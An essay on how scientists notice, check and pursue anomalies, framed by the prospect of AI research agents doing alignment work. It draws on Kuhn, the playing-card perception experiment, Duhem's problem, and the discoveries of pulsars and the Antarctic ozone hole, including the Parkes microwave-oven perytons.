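# How scientists notice anomalies and pursue them, and what this implies for automated alignment research

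## What an anomaly is and how its discovery has been studied

A scientific anomaly is a result that conflicts with what researchers expected from current theory or experience. The word goes back to Greek astronomy, where it meant a non-uniform motion in the sky. Kuhn (1962) described anomalies as "violations of expectation" in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which still frames most discussion of the subject. Historians study anomalies because many large changes in science began with one. Philosophers ask what a researcher ought to conclude from an anomaly, and psychologists have tested how people perceive things that do not fit their expectations.

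An anomaly is a result that conflicts with what the observer expected. A temperature of 25 °C is normal in a garden but alarming in a freezer. Two competent people can therefore disagree about whether the same number indicates a problem, and someone with no expectation cannot notice an anomaly.

How anomalies are noticed now has practical importance for alignment research, which is work on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and on finding out when they do not. Developers may hand alignment experiments to research agents, which are AI systems that plan and run research steps such as writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. If they do, an agent may be the first to read an odd result, and sometimes the only one.

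### From a strange result to an established one

Wilhelm Röntgen's discovery of X-rays, one of Kuhn's main examples, can be divided into four steps. The first is noticing the anomaly. On 8 November 1895, Röntgen was studying cathode rays, the streams that an electric discharge produces in an evacuated tube. He saw that a chemically coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing when it should have stayed dark.

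The researcher next checks whether the result is an artefact, meaning that the instrument, software or procedure produced it rather than the thing under study. The researcher also tries to rule out familiar causes. Röntgen, for example, had to make sure that cathode rays were not lighting the screen. Pursuit means spending time and resources on an idea, which does not require believing it. Röntgen spent seven weeks on the glow, rarely leaving the laboratory, and found that whatever caused it travelled in straight lines, cast shadows and was not deflected by magnets. Acceptance, which means treating an idea as established, came last and met some opposition. Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax.

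In practice the steps overlap. Röntgen's experiment with a magnet, for example, both tested a mundane explanation and explored the new rays. But the steps can still fail separately. A researcher may notice something odd and ignore it, or may spend years investigating an artefact.

### Expectation hides anomalies and also reveals them

Kuhn argued that discovery takes time and has a regular structure. It begins when researchers notice an anomaly, continues as they explore the area around it, and ends when they have adjusted their theory so that the anomalous result is expected. Until then, in his view, they know that something is there but not what it is.

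Kuhn's fullest example is oxygen. In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley collected the gas that comes off heated red oxide of mercury and took it for nitrous oxide. A year later he took it for common air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time believed burning bodies gave off. In France, Antoine Lavoisier also took the gas for common air at first, only purer, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and a main constituent of the atmosphere. Priestley never agreed. Kuhn argues that Lavoisier was ready to see a gas that Priestley could not because Lavoisier had doubted the phlogiston theory since at least 1772, when he deposited a sealed note saying that burning bodies absorb part of the atmosphere.

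A standard test delayed both men. To every two volumes of the gas they added one of nitric oxide, shook both together with water, which absorbed the product, and checked how much gas was left. In chemists' experience, ordinary air left about one volume and any other gas left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so both men identified it as air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost no gas remained. The test had worked well for years, but it relied on the assumption that no gas could behave as oxygen does. Kuhn found the same problem in the late recognition of nuclear fission. Chemists who bombarded uranium chose tests aimed mainly at heavy elements, so they missed the much lighter products.

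Yet Kuhn also held that novelty usually emerges only for someone "knowing with precision what he should expect". For example, a measurement that is 3 per cent off the predicted value stands out if the theory fixes that value to within 1 per cent, but not if it fixes it only to within 20 per cent. Specialised instruments and detailed theory narrow what scientists look at, but make small discrepancies visible within that area. Kuhn even thought scientists' reluctance to give up a theory was useful, because it keeps them from being distracted by every stray reading.

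This mechanism is plausible, but only a handful of examples support it. The oxygen story is mixed evidence, because the chemists' expectation about the residue was quite precise and still misled them. A precise expectation seems to help only when it covers the right quantity. Kuhn wrote in his preface that the way anomalies attract a community's attention still needed detailed study.

### The playing-card experiment

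Kuhn turned to an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman (1949), reported in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, for evidence that the pattern might lie in perception itself. They showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five playing cards each, one at a time, in a tachistoscope, a device that displays an image for a brief, controlled time. Between one and four of the five cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a black three of hearts or a red six of spades. Each card appeared three times at 10 milliseconds, three times at 30, and so on up to one second. After each exposure the students reported what they had seen, and two correct reports in a row counted as recognition.

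Students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds on average to recognise it, and an altered card for 114 milliseconds. They recognised every normal card when it was shown for 350 milliseconds, but only 89.7 per cent of the altered cards when shown for a full second.

In the meantime, all but one of the 28 at some point described an altered card, often with confidence, as a normal one. One student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half saw the red spades and clubs in compromise colours such as purple or brown, and 16 were at times so confused that they could no longer make out the card at all. Some felt that something was wrong before they could say what. Six focused on the direction the suit symbols pointed, which was wrong for the suit they thought they were seeing, and four of those six went on to identify the card.

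Experience with altered cards helped a great deal, and experience with normal cards did not:

| What the student had already seen | Average time to recognise an altered card |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 360 ms |
| Only normal cards | 420 ms |
| One altered card | 230 ms |
| Two or three altered cards | 84 ms |

The gap between 360 and 420 milliseconds was not statistically significant. Bruner and Postman admitted that their design did not separate the kind of experience from a card's place in the series. They argued that practice with the device could not explain much of the improvement, because practice on normal cards brought none. The order of the effects deserves more trust than their size, because the overall figure of 114 milliseconds cannot be a plain average of the rows. At most half of any student's altered cards could fall in the 84-millisecond row.

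Later work has complicated the interpretation. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, with a mixed outcome. It quotes the finding of that repeat, Horner and Tung's *Playing Cards with Thomas Kuhn* (2011), as "inconsistent with an interpretation of resistance to incongruities". Kuhn had taken the idea of resistance from the original study. *Strength of socio-political attitudes moderates electrophysiological responses to perceptual anomalies* summarises work by Sleegers and colleagues in which participants failed to detect reverse-coloured cards, but their pupils still widened more than in a control condition with normal cards. This suggests that people can respond physically to a mismatch they never report.

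Kuhn left open whether the experiment was a metaphor for scientific discovery or showed something about the mind that produces it. The experiment differs from scientific work in that a student had a tenth of a second to look, while a scientist may have a month to study a chart. The finding in the table that people who have recently met one violation are quicker to see the next carries over most naturally to science.

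### Anomalies that people recognise only afterwards

Kuhn held that discovery begins with awareness of an anomaly. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (1992), Lightman and Gingerich argued that this order is sometimes reversed. In these cases, scientists know a fact for years but treat it as a given or ignore it. They realize that the old theory never explained it only after a new theory does. Lightman and Gingerich called this retrospective recognition "retrorecognition".

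Lightman and Gingerich's clearest example spans about fourteen centuries. Seen from Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn occasionally appear to reverse direction against the stars, but only around the time when the sun is opposite them in the sky. In Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, each planet rides on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth, and the planet moves backward when it reaches the point of the small circle nearest to us. The geometry doesn't tie that moment to the sun's position, so Ptolemy set the speeds to make the two always coincide. In Copernicus's sun-centred system the coincidence is unavoidable, because the planet appears to move backward when the Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth lies between the planet and the sun. Lightman and Gingerich found no one, including Copernicus, who remarked that Ptolemy's assumption was odd until Gemma Frisius did so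 a generation after Copernicus.

The flatness problem in cosmology, by contrast, was noticed early. Let Ω be the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to the kinetic energy of its expansion. In the standard Big Bang model, any departure of Ω from exactly 1 grows with time. Cosmologists were confident that Ω today lies between 0.1 and 10, so in the first instants it must have been within about one part in 10<sup>59</sup> of 1. Robert Dicke pointed this out in 1969, but few of his colleagues thought it needed a physical explanation. The physicist Charles Misner later recalled of this period, "I just couldn't see how to play with those equations". In 1981 Alan Guth proposed inflation, a very brief and very fast early expansion that would push Ω close to 1 from almost any starting value, and many cosmologists then came to regard the balance as a serious puzzle.

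The Ptolemaic case is discouraging for anyone who hopes to detect anomalies in advance. Comparing Ptolemy's predictions with observations would not have exposed the coincidence, because he had built it into his tables. One could instead list the facts that a theory assumes without deriving and ask which look like suspicious coincidences. Dicke did roughly that, twelve years before Guth. But a theory can contain many such assumptions, and without a rival theory it is hard to tell which matter. The astronomer Margaret Geller objected to the flatness problem on this ground, arguing that because there is only one universe, we have no basis for saying how probable its starting conditions were. It is also hard to estimate how many such facts scientists have not yet recognized as anomalies. They record the facts, but Lightman and Gingerich concede that anomalies of this sort are hard to document,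 because at first people do not see them as needing an explanation.

### Which assumption is at fault?

Even when everyone sees an anomaly, its cause still has to be found. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this difficulty in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He wrote that a physicist who tests a hypothesis never derives the prediction from that hypothesis alone. The derivation also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works or that the list of planets is complete. If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A<sub>1</sub> to A<sub>n</sub> together imply a prediction P, and P turns out false, then at least one of H, A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub> is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone.

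Duhem's best-known illustration is Léon Foucault's test of Newton's theory of light. Newton had supposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found that light travels slower in water. Many physicists concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted Newton's system as a whole, which also included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and that determined physicists could have built a different projectile theory to fit Foucault's result. He also cited a case in which a physicist did save a hypothesis this way. Otto Wiener's experiment seemed to refute a hypothesis about the direction of vibration in polarised light, but Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep the hypothesis by changing the assumption about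 which form of energy measures the light's intensity.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must infer the location of an illness from symptoms of the whole body because he cannot take the patient apart as a watchmaker would a watch. In everyday laboratory work, though, researchers can often test an auxiliary assumption separately, by swapping the detector or rerunning the analysis with other software. Checking for an artefact consists largely of such tests. Each test relies on further assumptions, but usually on ones that researchers have better reason to trust. When no such test is available, scientists have to judge what to revise, and the philosopher Imre Lakatos later argued that they can be right to protect a central theory by revising something else.

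### Working on an idea without believing it

A researcher who cannot yet tell whether an anomaly is an error still has to decide what to do next. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan separated the question of what to work on from the question of what to believe. Fischer (2025) explains the distinction in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*. Scientists who accept a theory treat it as if it were true, for example when they rely on it to design a measuring device. Scientists who pursue a theory work on it, and they often choose theories that are "patently less acceptable, less worthy of belief" than the competition. Laudan wanted to explain how new theories get started. A young theory has had few tests and has solved few problems, so if scientists worked only on theories they had reason to accept, they would never develop a new one far enough to deserve acceptance.

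He proposed that scientists accept the theory that has solved the most problems, weighted by importance, but pursue the research tradition that is solving problems at the highest rate, even if its total is still small. Fischer objects that the second rule gives little help in advance, because it includes no method for measuring the rate or weighing one problem against another. The rule is even harder to apply to a new anomaly, since nobody has solved anything with it yet.

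An older idea from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, that deciding whether to pursue something is like making an investment, fits anomalies better. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) develops it as a trade-off between what researchers might learn, how likely they are to learn it, and the time and resources the work will take. For example, a physicist who gives a strange reading one chance in twenty of being real can sensibly spend a week on it if a real effect would matter enough, but refuse to spend five years. The estimates are rough, and Duerr and Fischer do not expect scientists to reduce them to a formula. Still, the approach explains why scientists should not stop investigating an anomaly only because it is probably an artefact, even though that is a good reason not to accept it as real.

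### The trouble with learning from famous cases

Most of what historians know about these decisions comes from case histories, and they usually chose the cases because the anomaly proved important. Kuhn describes his own examples as selected discoveries, and he took them only from the physical sciences. At least one other investigator saw the same glow as Röntgen but discovered nothing, and Kuhn gives him one sentence and a footnote.

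Histories of discovery show how successful discoverers worked, sometimes in great detail, but not how often the same conduct fails to produce a discovery. Suppose that twenty researchers each spend a year on an odd reading, and that one finds a new effect while the other nineteen find faulty equipment. The historian writes about the one, and readers conclude that persistence works. Such a history can't be used to estimate the hit rate, which is the share of real anomalies that researchers flag, or the false alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary results that they flag as anomalous. To estimate these rates, someone must also record the ordinary results and the missed anomalies.

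Histories of anomalies that turned out to be errors correct part of the bias, as do laboratory studies that follow scientists before anyone knows which surprises will matter. The most direct remedy is the planted anomaly, an irregularity that an experimenter puts into data or results to test whether someone notices it. Bruner and Postman used an early one, a red six of spades, and could count every miss because they had painted the cards themselves.

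## Pulsars, 1967: a faint signal read from paper charts

Pulsars are collapsed stars about 20 kilometres across. As they spin, they sweep a beam of radio waves around the sky, so a telescope on Earth receives a regular series of pulses. Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a graduate student at Cambridge, found the first one in 1967 while she was working on something else. Others had come close to the same discovery, so we can compare what she did with what they did.

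Her supervisor, Antony Hewish, wanted to find quasars, distant and very compact sources of radio waves. Unlike extended sources, compact ones flicker when their waves cross the uneven gas streaming from the sun. To catch the flicker, Hewish designed a telescope whose receivers responded within a tenth of a second, which was unusually fast for radio astronomy. Its 2,048 wire antennas were spread over four and a half acres. The sky drifted through its view as the Earth turned, and the survey covered the same sky at least once a week.

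Bell Burnell (1979) recalled in *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* that the telescope's recorders produced 96 feet of chart a day, in ink on paper, and that she read all of it by eye. The group had decided not to computerise the output at first because they wanted to look at the data themselves until they knew how the new telescope behaved. They also thought a person could recognise signals of different character, which was hard to program a computer to do. Hewish (1974), in *Pulsars and High Density Physics*, described how they separated real sources from interference. They marked each flickering source on a chart of the sky and added new points every week, because interference was unlikely to turn up twice at the same celestial position.

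### A quarter of an inch of "scruff"

After reading a few hundred feet of chart, Bell could recognise both flickering sources and interference. Six to eight weeks into the survey, she noticed a trace that looked like neither, which she called "scruff". Bell Burnell's *Reflections on the discovery of pulsars (pulsating radio stars)* gives its length as a quarter of an inch in the 400 feet of chart produced by one scan of the sky, or about one part in 19,000.

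When she could not classify a trace, she marked it with a question mark. In an interview for the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*, she recalled looking at this one and thinking, "You've seen something like this before", and remembering that it had come from the same bit of sky. She took out the earlier charts and found that the scruff was often missing, but whenever it appeared, it was in the same place among the stars. The earliest trace dated from 6 August.

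Most of the students in Bruner and Postman's card experiment forced an altered card into a familiar category. Bell had two familiar categories for the signal but used neither, probably in part because she could study the charts for as long as she wanted and compare old ones with new ones.

The early evidence was mixed. The source crossed the telescope's view at night, when flickering should be weakest. Hewish first suspected interference and then, by late September, a flare star. The source's position also seemed to shift by up to 90 seconds of right ascension, the celestial equivalent of longitude, which counted against an origin in the sky. After learning that the signal came in pulses, Hewish reanalysed the charts and found that the position was constant. Changes in the signal's strength had only made it seem to move. A group that insisted on a steady position from the start would have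 dropped the signal in September.

### The checks, and what each one ruled out

The first check was the timing. Because the Earth moves around the sun as it spins, the stars return to the same position every 23 hours and 56 minutes, while human activity follows a 24-hour day. The scruff reappeared on the stars' schedule, called sidereal time, which ruled out almost every local source of interference, the exception being other astronomers, who also work on sidereal time.

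Bell then made faster recordings, which spread each second over more paper. For weeks she recorded only noise, because the source had faded. On 28 November she caught it, and saw pulses one and a third seconds apart. A flaring star could not explain such regularity, but the pulses also made an artefact look more likely, because no known star could vary that fast. Hewish first thought they were man-made, and immediately asked colleagues at other observatories whether any of their equipment might be causing interference at that sidereal time. The group ruled out radar echoes from the Moon, satellites in peculiar orbits and the effects of a large metal building just south of the telescope.

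Hewish also suspected that Bell had wired the telescope wrongly. To check, two colleagues, Scott and Collins, looked for the pulses with a second telescope that had its own receivers. The pulses appeared five minutes later than expected because the group had miscalculated when the source would come into view. The detection ruled out an instrumental fault. Bell Burnell says that if the error had been 25 minutes, they would all have gone home before the pulses appeared.

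John Pilkington then measured the signal's dispersion, which is how much later its low frequencies arrived than its high ones. Free electrons in space cause this by slowing radio waves. The delay grows with the number of electrons along the path and falls with the square of the frequency. Hewish, Bell and colleagues announced the discovery in *Observation of a Rapidly Pulsating Radio Source*, where they reported that pulses at 80.5 megahertz arrived about 0.2 seconds after those at 81.5. If space contains 0.2 electrons per cubic centimetre, that corresponds to a distance of 65 parsecs, or roughly 200 light years. This was an upper limit, since the source might produce some of the delay itself. The source also had to lie far outside the solar system, because its position did not shift measurably as the Earth moved. The pulse at any one frequency lasted no more than 16 milliseconds. Light travels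 4,800 kilometres in that time, so the source could not be larger than that.

A small, distant and very regular source could in principle be a transmitter built by another civilisation. Hewish reasoned that such a transmitter would probably be on a planet, whose orbit around its star would alternately shorten and lengthen the interval between pulses. He timed the pulses daily from 11 December and found only the effect of the Earth's orbit. In *The SETI Episode in the 1967 Discovery of Pulsars*, Penny (2013) points out that this was not conclusive, because a civilisation could place its transmitter far from any star. Bell Burnell told Penny that the idea had always been a joke, but he concludes that Hewish and Martin Ryle, the head of the group, took it seriously for about three weeks.

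On 21 December, while reading a chart of a different part of the sky, Bell saw more scruff. She found it on earlier charts too and went out to the observatory in the early hours. The receiver worked badly in the cold, but she kept it going for the five minutes she needed and recorded pulses 1.2 seconds apart. She thought it very unlikely that two civilisations would choose the same odd frequency and the same time to signal to Earth. Penny points out that civilisations might be common. The second source was stronger evidence against a one-off cause, such as a strange satellite, than against civilisations. By mid-January Bell had found two more sources.

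When the Cambridge group submitted its paper in February 1968, it had accepted that the signal came from the stars, but nobody yet had the right explanation for it. The paper tentatively suggested that a white dwarf or a neutron star, both very dense remnants of ordinary stars, was vibrating. Thomas Gold then proposed that the pulses came from a rotating neutron star and predicted that they would gradually slow down, which observers soon confirmed.

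Much of this detail comes from memory, which is not always accurate. For example, Bell Burnell recalled that the 1968 paper mentioned another civilisation, but the paper mentions only the possibility of a planet orbiting a star. The measurements are better documented than what the participants thought and felt.

### Others who saw the signals

In August 2007 Charles Schisler, a retired US Air Force radar operator, told a pulsar conference in Montreal that he had also picked up pulsars in 1967, while working at a missile-warning station in Alaska. *Charles Schisler, radio astronomer of 1967, and his Messier Objects type list* (2007) describes a signal he saw moving across the sky as a star would. He had learned to navigate by the stars on bombers, so he looked for it again the next day, and it came back after 23 hours and 56 minutes. In his spare time he drove for hours to a library, where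 he found a catalogue of radio sources and identified his signal as the Crab Nebula, which contains a pulsar. According to Physics Today's *Air force had early warning of pulsars* (2007), he logged around a dozen sources, some of them pulsars.

Schisler noticed something odd and made the same timing check as the Cambridge group. But his commander was not interested, the work was classified, and his screens could not show a series of pulses. The catalogue may also have made the signal seem already explained. The radar filtered out steady sources, so anything it showed had to be varying rapidly. A radio astronomer would have known this and asked why. It is unclear whether Schisler saw the Crab before Bell's first trace on 6 August, since he started at the station only in June.

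Bell Burnell's slides include a case in which an observer missed another pulsar. During a survey in Europe, one pen recorder had been misbehaving, and early one morning in the last week it began to sweep rhythmically. The observer swore, thumped it, saw it stop and went home. He had made the first observation of that pulsar, but he wrote nothing in the logbook, and nobody searched the survey's data after the Cambridge announcement. Blaming the recorder was reasonable because it had a known fault, but he never tested that explanation.

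### The microwave ovens at Parkes

Persistence can also trace an anomaly to an ordinary source. From 1998 onward, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded brief signals, called perytons, that turned out to come from a kitchen. Like pulsar signals, they arrived later at lower frequencies, as if they had travelled a long way through space. They also resembled the first known fast radio burst, a millisecond flash that Parkes had recorded in 2001 and that seemed to come from another galaxy. This resemblance cast doubt on whether such bursts were real.

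There was good reason to suspect that perytons were an artefact, because they appeared in all 13 of the telescope's beams at once, which a distant source would not do, and occurred mostly in office hours, with a peak around lunch. Nobody knew the cause until Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, traced them to the site's microwave ovens. A monitor installed in December 2014 showed that three new perytons coincided with emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range in which such ovens operate. It also recorded hundreds of similar emissions without a peryton, so a running oven could not be the whole explanation.

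The team tried to produce a peryton by heating mugs of water in a microwave oven. The first session yielded one, possibly from a different oven that someone was using, and the second yielded none. On 17 March 2015 they stopped the oven mid-cycle by opening its door, and detected three bright perytons at the exact moments they did so. Opening the door produced a peryton about half the time, and only when the oven had a clear line of sight to the receiver. The same analysis gave evidence against an oven as the source of the 2001 burst. The burst had appeared in only three beams, the dish had blocked the line of sight from the staff kitchen, and the visitors' centre, which had its own oven, was closed when the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning.

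Perytons would have passed a rough version of the Cambridge dispersion check, although, unlike pulsars, they did not follow the frequency law exactly. They would have failed the timing check, because they recurred on the staff's schedule rather than with the stars, as the scruff did. Recurrence is therefore useful evidence mainly when a researcher checks what schedule it follows.

### Does "chance" describe what Bell did?

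The sociologist Robert Merton described a "serendipity pattern" in research, in which a surprising observation leads to a new theory or extends an old one. *Serendipity and its study* (Foster and Ellis, 2014) quotes his 1948 definition of such an observation as "unanticipated, anomalous and strategic". It is unanticipated if it bears on theories that the research was not testing, anomalous if it conflicts with prevailing theory or established facts, and strategic if it has implications for general theory. The scruff eventually met all three conditions, but in August 1967 Bell could judge only the first two, which perytons also met. The third condition helps historians classify a discovery, but Bell could not have used it to decide whether to spend another week on the signal.

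Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, drew on Merton's archives to distinguish four types, according to whether the researcher had a specific problem in mind and what the finding solved:

| Type | Researcher's aim | What the finding solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | A specific problem | A different problem | Buchner wanted proteins from bacteria and found that yeast extract without cells still ferments sugar |
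| Mertonian | A specific problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Goodyear, trying to make rubber withstand heat, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | No specific problem | An existing problem | Fahlberg, studying sugar in general, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
| Stephanian | No specific problem | A problem that arose later | Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later used the idea for safety glass |

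Bell's discovery best fits Yaqub's Walpolian type of serendipity, since she was surveying quasars and found evidence of neutron stars, which Baade and Zwicky had proposed in 1934. Yaqub's discussion of how serendipity arises, including through observers' routines and instruments, is more informative here than the type.

Luck played a part, since Hewish chose fast receivers to study quasars and they happened to suit pulsars. Such luck may be common. *Predictable serendipity* reports that about one in six major discoveries involved a serendipitous moment, usually after researchers had started using a new tool. But the survey kept returning to the same sky, so Bell had more than one chance to notice the scruff. After recognising the first pulsar as a series of pulses, she found three more within weeks, much as the students in the card experiment were quicker after seeing one altered card.

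After the first discoveries, Bell went back through several miles of charts, which gives a rough check on what she had missed. She found some faint candidates, but nothing as definite as the first four. This suggests that she had caught most signals of that strength the first time, although she did both readings herself. Her discovery owed little to chance, beyond a pulsar happening to be in the quasar data.

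Bell Burnell attributes the discovery to her familiarity with a telescope she had helped to build, the time she had as a research student to follow up anomalies, and a fear of being thrown out of Cambridge that made her thorough. These causes are plausible, but nobody has compared her with equally thorough students who found nothing. She also doubts that a computer would have found pulsars, because nobody would have programmed it to look for them. A program that kept only known types of signal would have discarded the scruff, and automatic screening in general carries this risk. But the group tested whether a trace recurred at the same celestial position, which requires no knowledge of pulsars. A program could have run the same test if it had recorded unclassified traces.

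## The ozone hole, 1983 to 1985: low readings flagged by software

The ozone hole is a severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica each southern spring, around October. Researchers measure the total ozone above a place in Dobson units. One unit equals a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure, and a typical value is about 300. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably. They used ground-based readings from the Survey's Halley Bay station. A NASA satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not reported the loss first.

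NASA's software never discarded data, according to Richard McPeters, who led the agency's Ozone Processing Team. The popular story that it threw away the low readings often serves as a cautionary tale about outliers, as Smyth notes in *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page of teaching material for statistics. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim tried to trace the story in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Colleagues had heard it but could supply no facts, so he wrote to NASA. McPeters replied that it came from a colleague who was not involved in ozone processing at the time and gave a wrong answer on the television programme *NOVA*.

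The software had flagged the low readings as doubtful, and NASA's team was studying them almost a year before the British paper appeared. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who had both worked on the satellite data, give the fullest account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

| Date | British Antarctic Survey | NASA |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | Shanklin asks NASA whether satellites confirm low ozone at Halley Bay | The satellite records low ozone, but nobody has processed the data |
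| June 1984 | | The team processes the October 1983 data and finds many flags |
| Mid-1984 | | A check against the South Pole station contradicts the satellite |
| October to November 1984 | Shanklin writes up the decline for his colleagues | New South Pole readings agree with the satellite |
| December 1984 | | The team submits a conference abstract |
| May 1985 | The paper appears in *Nature* | |
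| August 1985 | | The team shows its first map of the hole in Prague |

### How the software handled very low ozone

The satellite, Nimbus-7, carried two instruments that measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere, and software calculated the amount of ozone from this light. A small error in the measured light could change the answer a great deal, so the algorithm started from standard profiles, which described how much ozone typically lies at each altitude. The version in use in 1984 had 21 profiles, with total ozone ranging from 200 to 650 units. If the real atmosphere resembled one of them, the software could treat the difference as a small correction. If ozone was far outside that range, the software had no suitable starting point and flagged the result as unreliable.

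McPeters put the lower threshold at 180 units, and called it reasonable because nobody had reliably measured less before 1983. Bell had read her raw charts by eye, but one of the satellite's instruments alone made about 50 million measurements a year. Transmission errors or noise were bound to corrupt some of them, so a flagged value of 150 could mean either a real loss of ozone or a garbled signal.

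The number of flags was more informative than any single flag. Random errors should produce flags at a fairly steady rate, but the team's quality checks on the October 1983 data showed a sudden increase. The range check therefore alerted NASA to the hole, although the popular story blames it for hiding the hole.

The software flagged low readings only when they fell below 180 units, so it reacted late. Satellites had recorded values of around 200 units over Antarctica as far back as 1970, but readings in the hole first fell below 180 in October 1983. A drop from 300 units to 200 is a loss of a third, yet it would have raised no flag. Bhartia said in an interview with Hansen (2012), *Discovering the ozone hole*, that the 1981 data already contained hints of the hole.

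To calculate the flagged values, the team extrapolated linearly from its two lowest ozone profiles, those for 200 and 250 units. The profile for 150 units, for example, is the 200-unit profile minus the difference between the 250-unit and 200-unit profiles. Balloon measurements later showed that the extrapolated profiles had the wrong shape in the lower stratosphere, but the maps based on them were still fairly accurate.

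### A trusted instrument gave the wrong reading

NASA's team did not see the October 1983 data until June 1984. Contamination had degraded both instruments within a year, and the team had no good correction for total ozone until about 1983. Slow computers and the lack of digital links then kept the processing about nine months behind.

The team first suspected the satellite, which was in its sixth year although NASA had designed it to last one. After ruling out a malfunction, they looked for a measurement from the ground. The South Pole station had a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures ozone by comparing sunlight at different ultraviolet wavelengths, and its readings had long been a reliable check on satellites. The instrument showed 300 Dobson units when the satellite showed fewer than 180.

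The South Pole reading was wrong because the operators had used the wrong wavelengths. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1986), in *Total ozone decrease at South Pole, Antarctica, 1964–1985*, withdrew the station's data for October to December 1983. The rest of their record showed that ozone had fallen by roughly 20 per cent since the mid-1960s, with the largest decreases in October and November.

The team faced Duhem's problem, because the two readings could not both be right. Hesitating was reasonable, since an ageing satellite gave an unprecedented value and a trusted station gave a normal one. But as the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) points out in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the satellite's readings outside the polar region were normal, which made a general fault less likely. Neither he nor Bhartia and McPeters describe anyone checking the South Pole instrument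 in 1984, and its expected reading may have made a check seem unnecessary.

The following spring the station sent its October 1984 readings directly to the team, and the readings agreed with the satellite data. By December the team was confident enough to submit an abstract to a conference in Prague.

### Theory pointed to another altitude and another season

Scientists already suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and air conditioners, could destroy ozone. They expected the loss to show first at about 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally. There is not much ozone at that height, so they expected the total to fall by only about 1 per cent a decade, a change that natural variation and instrument drift would hide for ten years or more. Farman and colleagues objected that these estimates came from models of a single latitude, 30° north, and that people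 often accepted them as global by default. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone* (Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, 1986) put the spring loss at Halley Bay at about 30 per cent. Researchers later found that reactions on ice particles in polar clouds, little studied at the time, were critical to the loss.

Expectations also slowed the British group. Jonathan Shanklin, who processed its data, described the discovery in an interview with Norton (1999), *Jon Shanklin*. He had wanted to reassure visitors at an open day that spray cans were not harming the ozone layer, so he compared recent readings with those from about ten years earlier. The October values were lower. Joseph Farman, who led the ozone work, was unconvinced. Earlier research had shown that Antarctic ozone varied least from day to day in the southern autumn, so he expected a trend to appear then. October values depended on when the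 spring warming arrived, and one low year meant little. Farman's knowledge was sound, but it led him to mistake a real decline for noise. Shanklin had no theoretical background in the subject and no view about which month mattered.

Shanklin kept finding low October ozone readings as he worked through a backlog of observations. Scientists had left these on sheets of paper, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Shanklin thought the backlog may have helped, because he was comparing new readings directly with much older ones, whereas someone who kept up with the data might have looked only at the current year. His written analysis of November 1984 convinced Farman and their colleague Brian Gardiner.

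The seasonal pattern helped rule out artefacts, because an instrument fault would have had to appear every October and be gone by March. During the southern summer of 1981–82, the group had run a new instrument beside the old one at Halley Bay for two weeks, and the two agreed. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal drift. The station changed its observers every two years, so one person's habits could not explain the trend.

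The British group also had an expected range, but a much more specific one. *A visual history of the ozone hole* (Grevsmühl, 2017) describes a graph in the 1985 paper that shows the highest and lowest values at Halley Bay between 1957 and 1973 for each part of the observing season. The daily readings for October 1984 fell well below the lowest line. An October value of 200 units was extraordinary on that graph, but NASA's software accepted it as valid. A range this specific needs a long record. Halley Bay had 27 years of nearly continuous readings from one type of instrument, while Nimbus-7 had been in orbit for only six years.

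Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese researcher, had reported low values first. He measured them at Syowa station in 1982 and presented them at a conference in Greece in 1984, where they attracted little notice. Martin Heimann says in a comment below Schmidt's article that people there told Chubachi to check his calibration, though this is only one person's recollection. Shanklin thought that Chubachi could not have drawn a firm conclusion, because Syowa's record was patchy and the station was less well placed for observing the hole. Chubachi had found a real anomaly but lacked the long baseline that would have made it hard to dismiss.

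### How far to trust NASA's account

Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, and the accounts that support them are not fully independent, because Pukelsheim printed McPeters's letter and Schmidt relied on statements by both men. The accounts also differ slightly on when the processing took place. The 2018 account gives June 1984, McPeters's letter gives July, and Schmidt gives August.

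Farman told a less flattering version in an oral history interview, which a reader quotes below Schmidt's article. He said the software had flagged about 70 per cent of one October's data and that nobody was looking. But he agreed that NASA had not deleted the readings, and he thought the agency knew about the problem by about January 1985.

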